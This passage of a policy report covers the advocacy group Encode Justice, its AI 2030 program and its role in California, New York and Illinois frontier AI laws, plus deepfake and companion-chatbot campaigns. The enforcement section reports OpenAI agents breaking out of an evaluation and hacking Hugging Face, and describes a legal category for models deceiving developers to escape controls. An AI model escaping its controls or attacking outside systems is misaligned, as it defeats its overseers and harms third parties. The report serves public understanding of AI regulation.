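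The letter also called for international rules, with the aim of reaching binding agreements, and for talks that included China and countries that do not build advanced AI but will be affected by it. Domestically, it called for giving civil society, academics and the public more influence over AI policy, and industry less.

The letter did not ask anyone to stop building AI. The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause seven months earlier, but Encode Justice did not want to be mistaken for a Luddite movement and described its mission on its website as "to encode, not end code." Both organizations could agree on a license as a way to block a dangerous product without opposing the technology as a whole, but Congress did not create one.

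### AI 2030

Encode Justice published a much longer program, *AI 2030*, on May 16, 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). *AI 2030* contains 22 recommendations for governments and companies to carry out by 2030. The five authors were between 19 and 22 years old.

The table sorts the recommendations by the harm they address. "Present harms" includes job displacement, because *AI 2030* counts it among the harms "already with us." "Frontier models" includes the large-scale dangers those models might pose. A recommendation counts as "both" if its text addresses both categories, or if the harm exists now and has a catastrophic form, as with autonomous weapons.

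| Group | Present harms | Both | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection (9) | Disclosure of AI in political ads; limits on deepfakes; protection of free speech and anonymity; labels on AI output; notice that a chatbot is a machine; a way to opt out of embedded AI; control over personal data; public education; research to defend trust and truth | | |
| Rights and freedoms (4) | Impact assessments and audits; monitoring after release; redress for violated rights; research on bias | | |
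| Economic future (3) | A global retraining fund; bolder measures such as a basic income if needed | Research funding for AI that enhances people instead of replacing them | |
| Autonomous weapons (2) | | A treaty banning fully autonomous offensive weapons; investment in AI for peacekeeping | |
| International cooperation (4) | Wider sharing of AI's benefits and less environmental harm | A global research institute for AI safety; national rules on foundation models | A global authority over AI, particularly foundation models |
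| **Total (22)** | **16** | **5** | **1** |

Sixteen of the 22 recommendations address only present harms, five address both present harms and frontier models, and one addresses only frontier models. Three of these classifications are debatable. Monitoring after release could also catch a dangerous frontier model, and a basic income would matter most if AI became far more capable. The recommendation on national rules is mainly about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, but it also includes a call for countries to apply their non-discrimination laws. If all three were reclassified toward frontier models, the count would be 14 for present harms, six for both and two for frontier models.

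This list showed that Encode Justice was still concerned with present harms in 2024, and its wording also suggests this. Nearly every recommendation says what someone "should" do. Only two say what governments "must" do: protect free speech and anonymity, and give people redress when an AI system violates their rights.

But the recommendations differ enormously in ambition, from labels on synthetic images to the global authority for frontier models. The authority would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and track the movement of computing hardware around the world. In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* (Quach, 2024), an interview that Encode later reprinted, Revanur called this body "one of the central calls of the entire statement" and expected it to take years. Adam Billen, another of the five authors, thought two measures against present harms,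 watermarks on AI output and rules for political advertising, were closer to success.

Luke Drago, also an author, was more hopeful about cooperation on catastrophic risk. In South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, he said that both the United States and China had been open to dialogue on reducing it. Revanur told the same paper that she was glad Chinese policymakers were taking AI seriously, but saw some tension between Encode Justice's values and priorities and those that might be guiding some of the frameworks. If Drago was right, catastrophic risk was a promising starting point for an international agreement, even though few of the 22 recommendations dealt with it.

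*AI 2030* also dropped the license. The 2023 letter had put bias and loss of control into a single evaluation, but *AI 2030* covered them in separate recommendations. One called on governments to require impact assessments and fairness audits for systems that affect people's rights. The other called on them to track the training of foundation models, evaluate the most advanced ones and hold negligent developers liable. This was probably better policy, because a bail-scoring system and a frontier model need different tests, but it also let a legislature adopt the rules for one and ignore the other. Of the proposed institutions, only the global research institute fully combined the two subjects, since it was to work on both fairness and alignment.

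### Who signed it

The breadth of the list helped attract signatures from both camps. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, both signed. Signatories from the frontier safety side included Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. According to *AI 2030*, an announcement on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the document had more than 300 signatories about a day after its launch.

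Different audiences heard about different people. That announcement named Russell, Kokotajlo and the physicist Max Tegmark, but neither Wiley nor Mitchell. A Washington Post report that Encode reprinted named Wiley and the former New York mayor Bill de Blasio, but neither Russell nor Kokotajlo. This was not dishonest. A document with 22 demands can gather support this way, because readers can approve of the names and demands they recognize without having to rank them against the rest.

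The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the camps agreed on priorities. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, told the South China Morning Post that the appeal was a "comprehensive approach" focused on "inclusivity and safety." Neil Zhu Xiaohu, who founded the Centre for Safe AGI in China, mentioned only safety and listening to the young. Signing does not show that Wiley would spend her organization's time on tracking computer chips, or that Russell would spend his on political advertising. But it was something of an achievement for five students that each was willing to appear in public beside people with the other set of worries, a year after the quarrel of 2023.

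The combined message also reached readers concerned with digital rights. In June 2024, EFF introduced Encode Justice to its supporters with a passage that named algorithmic bias and then warned of losing human control over AI. Most of the wording came from Encode Justice's website, so EFF was publicizing an ally's views and not necessarily adopting them.

### Is governing AI "not zero-sum"?

The 2023 letter said that AI governance is "not zero-sum," meaning that one camp can gain without the other losing. A single policy that helps both camps is enough to prove this, and such policies exist. If a cleverly worded request can defeat an image model's safeguards, a student can use it to make a sexual picture of a classmate, and a similar trick may get someone else instructions for a poison. A rule that makes developers test their safeguards and report failures would help with both problems.

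Both camps can also use the same expertise. Revanur told Qureshi that state offices enforcing AI laws may lack the experts and money they need. An engineer hired by such an office to examine safety plans could also help a civil rights agency question the maker of a hiring tool. Research on how models reach their answers might reveal a racial bias as well as a dangerous goal.

These examples don't settle the dispute, because the critics' argument doesn't depend on AI governance being zero-sum. Suppose a legislature is about to pass two laws against algorithmic discrimination and none on frontier models. A joint campaign then attracts so much interest that the legislature instead passes three AI laws, two on frontier models and one on discrimination. The total has gone up, so the contest was not zero-sum, but the algorithmic justice camp has lost a law. Its members need to know whether their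 own share will shrink.

Work on catastrophic risk might take time and money away from work on algorithmic justice. Revanur told Mozilla that there were more issues than Encode Justice had the capacity to take on, and that lawmakers used to listen politely and then turn to "like 20 other political priorities." When a committee spends an afternoon on bioweapons, it has less time for bail. A regulator with a fixed budget also has to divide it between testing whether a model helps with a pathogen, which takes biologists and secure facilities, and testing hiring tools, which takes statisticians and the records of real applicants.

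The scope of a law is a harder problem. The letter called for a "precisely scoped" license that would cover both general-purpose AI and high-risk narrow uses. A rule for the largest models affects a handful of companies, but adding narrow uses gives hospitals, banks, employers and police departments a reason to lobby against it. A sponsor short of votes will be tempted to cut those uses first, and the frontier laws that Encode later helped to pass do not regulate bail scores.

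Sometimes the aims conflict directly. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticized the 2023 pause letter partly because it missed the prospect of Google and Microsoft dominating the American AI market. A demanding license could add to their dominance, because large companies can most easily afford the tests and lawyers. *AI 2030* recognized the danger and said that the global authority should not "unduly stifle" competition. An exemption for small developers would help, but limiting who can spread the most dangerous capabilities will always leave some power with the companies that already have them.

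Myers West mainly objected that hypothetical, long-term risks distract "from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now." The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2024) likewise argued that existential risk diverts attention because it grabs headlines. A joint campaign might make the distraction worse, even if everyone involved were sincere. Signatures from civil rights groups can make a frontier AI bill look like a bill about justice, and after it passes, legislators can say they have dealt with AI.

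The best reply is that attention to AI can grow. By Revanur's account, lawmakers had shown little interest in Encode Justice when it talked mainly about bias and surveillance, but they came back because of ChatGPT. If alarm about powerful AI persuades a legislator to meet with an advocate, the advocate can also raise deepfakes or hiring tools. Encode Justice kept pressing for deepfake legislation after it took up catastrophic risk. But Revanur's account is one advocate's recollection, and we can't tell from it whether lawmakers were responding to fears of catastrophe or to general excitement over a popular chatbot.

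Encode's later priorities partly support both sides. It kept working on deepfakes, so catastrophic risk did not entirely crowd out present harms. But by 2026, Encode no longer mentioned racial bias in automated decisions when it introduced itself. Catastrophic risk may have displaced that issue, but so may deepfakes and chatbots, which were newer and which Revanur's generation encountered every day.

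Revanur would probably answer that the order matters less than getting started. She told Qureshi that "politics is really all about sequencing," and that a modest law in one state makes it easier for another to go further. Her example was Illinois, whose legislature had just passed the third-party audit requirement that California dropped. This is good evidence that one frontier AI law can lead to a stronger one, but it does not show that a frontier law leads to one on bail scores or hiring software, which would need different sponsors and face different opponents.

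Neither the licensing letter nor *AI 2030* said what Encode Justice would do if legislators offered only the frontier half of its program. A small organization that held out for both halves might well have ended up with neither. But Wiley and Mitchell had signed the whole list, which gave no assurance that their half, algorithmic justice, would not be postponed.

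## What did it do for the frontier AI bills, and what do the laws require?

Encode Justice took up frontier AI as a separate issue in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. The laws it later supported in California, New York and Illinois apply to the few companies that train the largest models. Encode formally co-sponsored only the California bills. In New York and Illinois, it was one of the outside groups that supported the legislation.

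### Co-sponsoring a bill in Sacramento

As a co-sponsor, Encode had no vote, so its influence depended on Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who carried SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. Revanur told Qureshi that Wiener made many of the decisions, including how to weigh the trade-offs and how firmly to resist industry lobbyists. But Encode could hear about a proposed cut and argue against it before he decided.

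Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 with two other groups. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, brought expertise in catastrophic risk. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality, and its interests are most visible in CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give people outside the big companies access to expensive hardware. The California Senate's floor analysis of the second bill, *SB 53*, again lists Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, with the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI safety legislation, replacing the Center's fund.

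Encode specialized in recruiting allies. Revanur said it did much of the work of "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" behind SB 1047 and coordinating their letters of support. A legislator who has never heard of an AI safety nonprofit will know the unions in the district, and a famous actor can get a technical bill into the news. Encode also had a lawyer, Nathan Calvin, to go through the text line by line. Because the negotiations were private, outsiders can't tell which group secured which clause.

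### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. To count as one of the bill's "critical harms," an event had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before training it, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. Before releasing the model, developers would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to a third-party audit. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

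The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. Revanur pointed out that this was not strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. She thought the word "liability" alone had been enough to provoke opposition.

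The legislature passed the bill after what Revanur called an "absolute firestorm" on Twitter. Elon Musk posted in favor of the bill. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He also objected to regulating models by size. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system was making critical decisions or being used in a high-risk setting.

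An opponent of bail algorithms could have made that last objection, since a bail score is a small system used to make critical decisions. But it can't have been decisive for Newsom, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applied only to the largest models, regardless of where people use them. The main differences were that SB 53 required much less of the companies and that a commission he had appointed had recommended most of it.

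### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Senator Scott Wiener meanwhile introduced SB 53, at first a modest bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0. The working group published its final report in June 2025. On July 9, Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that SB 53 would also make the largest companies disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, as the working group had recommended.

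SB 53 required a company to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but did not set a standard for how safe a model had to be. The Assembly committee called this a "light-touch approach." A week after Wiener's announcement, the committee proposed strengthening the bill with annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

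The table compares the July text, including the committee's proposals, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the version that became law. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

| | July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Published on its website | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
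| Loss of control that a company must report | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Theft of model weights that a company must report | Any | Only if it causes death or injury |
| New whistleblower protections | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
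| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. Revanur acknowledged that the sponsors had to "negotiate away" the audits, which she considered central to the original bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

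Encode's clearest claim to have changed the text concerns internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work. A company may use its best model for months before selling it, or never sell it, and a law that applied only at release would miss any problems before then. Revanur said that industry wanted internal use out of the bill and that it stayed in mainly because Encode and its allies negotiated "really hard." Revanur is the only source for Encode's role, though the successive texts are consistent with this account, because internal use survived when much else did not. But the July version would have let the public read the companies' assessments, while the signed law sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

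She also told Qureshi that lab employees now have a secure channel for warning the state about internal deployments. The San Francisco Public Press was more critical in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), because late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for the law's new protections. An engineer who builds models but has no safety duties does not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, however, because the law says that other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower statute. Engineers outside the safety team have less protection than safety staff when they report something dangerous but legal.

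In the last weeks of negotiation over SB 53, OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode and Calvin in connection with Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. The Senate still approved the final text 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had already approved its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The original version was tougher than SB 53. It required annual safety reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

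Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge the companies for its costs.

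Illinois went further than California with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which copies most of California's definitions and adds an annual third-party audit. The House passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Lawmakers amended the text to answer concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect company secrets, and delayed the audits until 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

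In Illinois, a company's auditor must have access to its unredacted documents and no financial stake in it. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the fee depend on the result. It must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security. The audit checks whether the company has met its obligations, including following its own safety plan, so a company that follows a weak plan could still pass.

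The next table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
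| What they must publish | A basic report on each new model; large developers add a safety plan and summaries of their risk assessments | Same, with the plan "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York |
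| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees responsible for critical risks; an anonymous channel inside large companies | No provision | Same as California, plus protection for any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
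| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Encode's role | Formal co-sponsor | Supporter | Supporter |

All three laws leave enforcement to the state. An injured person cannot sue a developer under the New York or Illinois act, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A million-dollar fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more.

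The largest developers were already publishing safety plans. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings, and so did Revanur, who told Qureshi that the "real win" was building up states' ability to regulate AI in case the federal government fails to act. But a company that could once drop its plan when a competitor got ahead can now be penalized under the law for not following it or for misleading the public about it. The company can still rewrite the plan, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

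### What enforcement has shown

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and it has had little visible enforcement. The attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, and does not appear to have done so by early December. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027, so the public does not know how many incidents companies have reported.

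The best-known test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to Pho. This is unsurprising given the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident". Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk was on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer to escape its controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

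The July 2025 text might have led to a different answer, because it required a report if loss of control damaged property or cost someone money. SB 1047, which was broader still, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting on its own demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Wiener told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The hack might not have qualified under either text, but both would have made a mandatory report to the state more likely.

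This is a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent the first disaster. A model escaping without hurting anyone is the kind of warning regulators would most want, but SB 53 mostly lets companies not report such incidents.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and in August 2026 asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state also has choices to make that need no new legislation, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Verify*) argue that these will matter well beyond California. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead Newsom's working group.

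### Would SB 53 cover a bail score?

SB 53 would not cover the kind of algorithm that Encode Justice was founded to oppose. A bail tool fails the law's tests at every stage:

1. **It is not a foundation model.** SB 53 defines one as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A bail tool uses the records of past defendants and produces a score for one purpose.
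2. **It takes too little computing power.** COMPAS has 137 questions, and ProPublica's main analysis covered 7,214 defendants, which makes about a million answers. Fitting a formula to them by going through the data a thousand times, with ten operations per answer, would take about 10^10 operations. SB 53's threshold is ten million billion times higher.
3. **Its harm is not a catastrophic risk.** The law counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a biased score kept 10,000 people in jail who should have gone home, that would be 10,000 separate decisions, and none of them would fit the definition.

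The result would be almost the same if a court dropped its bail tool and asked a frontier model to score defendants. SB 53 would cover the model, but the developer's safety plan would only have to address catastrophic risk. The basic report on the model might help the defendant a little, because it has to state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If the developer had ruled out bail decisions, a defense lawyer could show that to the judge.

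New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so a bail score falls outside their laws too. A defendant would have to rely on other rules, such as the 2019 California act that requires bias reviews of bail tools.

In 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed a federal license that would have covered both bail tools and frontier models. The maker of a bail tool would have had to show that it was fair before a court could use it. A frontier developer would have had to answer for bias as well as catastrophic risk, whereas SB 53 makes developers answer only for catastrophic risk.

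SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored, does not cover the bail algorithm that prompted Encode's first work. Encode does not appear to have traded away regulation of bail scores to get the bill passed. SB 1047 already applied only to very large models, and there is no sign that anyone tried to add narrow systems to either bill. A law covering both would also have faced many more opponents. But Encode's joint program needed a law for each, and the two did not pass together.

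### Did the vetoed bill make SB 53 possible?

Revanur argued to Qureshi that SB 1047 had a "delayed payoff." The campaign had built a coalition, introduced legislators to the idea of regulating frontier models and given Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office. It had also caught Newsom's attention, and he said the bill had created its own weather system. She suggested that SB 53 might not have passed as it did without SB 1047.

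The rival explanation is that circumstances changed between the two bills. AI companies released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, that work through a problem at length before answering, and these made legislators more worried about AI. Newsom's working group then gave him a respectable set of proposals to sign. On this view, SB 53 was an easier bill to pass, the political conditions were more favorable, and it would have passed whatever Encode had done in 2024. Revanur accepted much of this. She called such criticisms fair and said that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory."

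The working group is weak evidence against her, because Newsom convened it in response to SB 1047. If the bill had died in committee, he would have had no veto to explain and much less reason to ask experts for an alternative. The group did shape SB 53. The legislature praises the group's principles in the law's findings, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as adopting key elements of the group's report. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The working group seems to have chosen among existing ideas and made them acceptable to the governor.

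The more capable models are a better rival explanation, but only a partial one. SB 53's findings cite advances in what models can do, and New York's legislature approved a frontier bill in the same year without having gone through a veto, so Sacramento politics was clearly not the only cause. Legislators in every state could see the same models, yet by the end of 2025 only California and New York had passed such laws. Better models can explain why legislators were more willing to act, but not why California had an experienced bill author, a coalition and a tested draft ready.

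Revanur also gave an argument against her own claim when she told Qureshi that advocates can make things worse by being "too aggressive too soon," and that SB 1047 might have had some of that effect. If so, a modest transparency bill might have become law in 2024, a year before SB 53, and SB 1047 would have delayed SB 53 instead of making it possible. This is hard to rule out, though in 2024 Newsom would have had no report from his own experts to justify signing such a bill.

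SB 1047 probably made SB 53 more likely and influenced its contents, but that doesn't mean Encode did. Wiener wrote both bills, two other organizations co-sponsored each of them, and SB 1047 might well have reached Newsom's desk without the unions and actors that Encode helped to recruit. The most believable claim for Encode's influence is the narrow one that it helped keep internal deployments in SB 53. It was one of several groups that helped the law as a whole to pass.

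Encode's role in New York and Illinois is harder to establish. Revanur said that California's law had made Encode's job easier in both states, because governors and legislators feel safer following another state. That doesn't show how much the outcome in either state depended on Encode.

### Does a weak law set a low standard?

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Critics could object that if other states and eventually Congress copy a law without audits or serious penalties, passing it may be worse than waiting for a stronger one. Qureshi put this objection to Revanur the day after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. Revanur replied that California's failure to require audits "clearly didn't stop Illinois," which she gave as an example of one state's modest law helping another go further.

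The history of the audit requirement supports her less than the timing suggests. In February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, Representative Daniel Didech proposed annual third-party audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), so the idea did not depend on that law. If it came from California at all, it could have come from SB 1047, which had required audits.

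California's law supplied much of the rest. Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, followed SB 53 so closely that it proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. The final act uses California's definitions almost word for word. The overlap may have made the audits easier to accept, since companies already had to meet most of the other requirements in California. OpenAI had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53, but it supported the Illinois bill and endorsed the similar state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

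New York is the best evidence for the critics. Its legislature had approved a stronger bill, and Hochul used California's SB 53 as the model for weakening it. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's. Without SB 53, she might have settled on a stronger compromise, but she disliked the original bill enough that she might also have vetoed it.

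A first law seems to set a reference point for later ones, which can weaken a stronger bill in one state and give another state a base to build on. Illinois went beyond California's standard, which is all Revanur needed to answer the strongest version of the objection. But she told Qureshi that even the Illinois law left "a lot of room for improvement," and that she wanted any federal law to go beyond it. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, and California would need to amend SB 53 to require any.

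## What does it still do about harms people already suffer?

Since 2024, Encode's work on present harms has mostly concerned the dangers to young people from sexual deepfakes and from chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. It campaigned for a federal law on deepfakes, asked a federal agency to investigate a chatbot company, and supported a mother who sued another chatbot company over her son's suicide. It has done little in public about courts, policing, hiring or surveillance, the subjects it started with.

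### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

A sexual deepfake is an AI-generated nude or sexual image of a real person. In a 2024 news report that Encode reprinted, Revanur said the victims included "teenage girls, literally high school students."

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. It forbids "knowingly publishing" intimate images of people without their consent, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The ban covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries," which are images generated or altered by computer, as the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* to the adult entertainment industry explained. The ban took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for their obligations under the law.

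Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to offer a way to report such images. They must delete a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces these requirements. The week before the deadline, it sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X (FTC, 2026). The FTC also told platforms to make requests easy to track, for example by numbering them (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

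If a girl reports a fake nude of herself on Monday morning, the platform should therefore remove it by Wednesday morning. If the platform ignores her, she can complain on an FTC website, and the platform risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). But she may have to make a new request if someone crops the picture or generates another.

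Encode says it "helped pass" the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Most of its visible effort went into the House of Representatives. In late 2024, after the Senate had approved the act and a related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation led more than 30 organizations in urging House leaders to pass both. Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigns for AI rules. According to Encode, the signatories included RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence; the conservative American Principles Project; the consumer group Public Citizen; and a software trade association. Encode and its partner also started a public petition.

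The House passed neither bill that year, so the sponsors had to reintroduce both in 2025. The Senate approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act a second time. Encode staff members Adam Billen and Sunny Gandhi wrote about both bills for the website Tech Policy Press, and Encode publicized a coalition's letter to the leaders of the House committee in charge.

Encode worked for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the act might well have passed without Encode's help. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and when enforcement began, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, credited First Lady Melania Trump. The 2024 letter and petition also supported the DEFIANCE Act, which has not become law, so the coalition's support was not enough by itself to get a bill passed.

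### What the DEFIANCE Act would add

The TAKE IT DOWN Act can punish the person who posts an image, but it does not compensate the person in it, as the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* (2026) pointed out. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), from a website that tracks the positions of members of Congress, gives the main terms:

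- **Who could be sued:** anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim had not consented, or recklessly ignored the question. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense.
- **Damages:** $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual losses and the defendant's profits.
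- **Time limit:** ten years from when the victim discovers the image or turns 18, whichever is later.
- **Privacy:** courts could let the victim sue under a pseudonym and keep the images out of public files.

Suppose a student makes a fake nude of a classmate for a friend who asked for it, and neither posts it. The platforms have nothing to remove, and the ban on publishing may not apply. Under the DEFIANCE Act, the classmate could sue both, but she would have to know who they were, and few teenagers could pay $150,000 in damages. The threat of a lawsuit would probably deter an adult with savings more than it would a fifteen-year-old or an anonymous stranger.

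Both measures focus on people who make or share images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers the platforms that host them. Neither sets safety standards for the image generator. This gap was conspicuous in January 2026, when graphic AI images spread on Elon Musk's platform X and caused an uproar. The Senate responded by unanimously passing the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

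The bill then stalled in the House. Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, returned to the Capitol in November to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026), but the House had still not voted by late November. If it doesn't vote before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to start again, as they did after 2024.

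### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. Her complaint alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and had "abusive and sexual interactions" with him, and that the companies had designed the product to make young users confuse fiction with reality.

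Encode responded that October with a statement supporting calls for accountability. Billen said it "shouldn't take a teen to die" for companies to protect their users. Encode also pointed out that Character.AI still hosted chatbots billed as "suicide prevention experts" that did not direct people to professional help. It asked for more transparency in systems aimed at young people, priority for users' safety, and investment in "prevention mechanisms," but did not say what a chatbot should do when a child mentions suicide. The following spring it supported Garcia in court with its amicus brief.

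### The complaint against Replika

On January 28, 2025, Encode joined the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project in asking the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that makes Replika. The app offers AI companions, including girlfriends and boyfriends. The Tech Justice Law Project was also involved in the suit against Character.AI.

Federal law forbids companies from using deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

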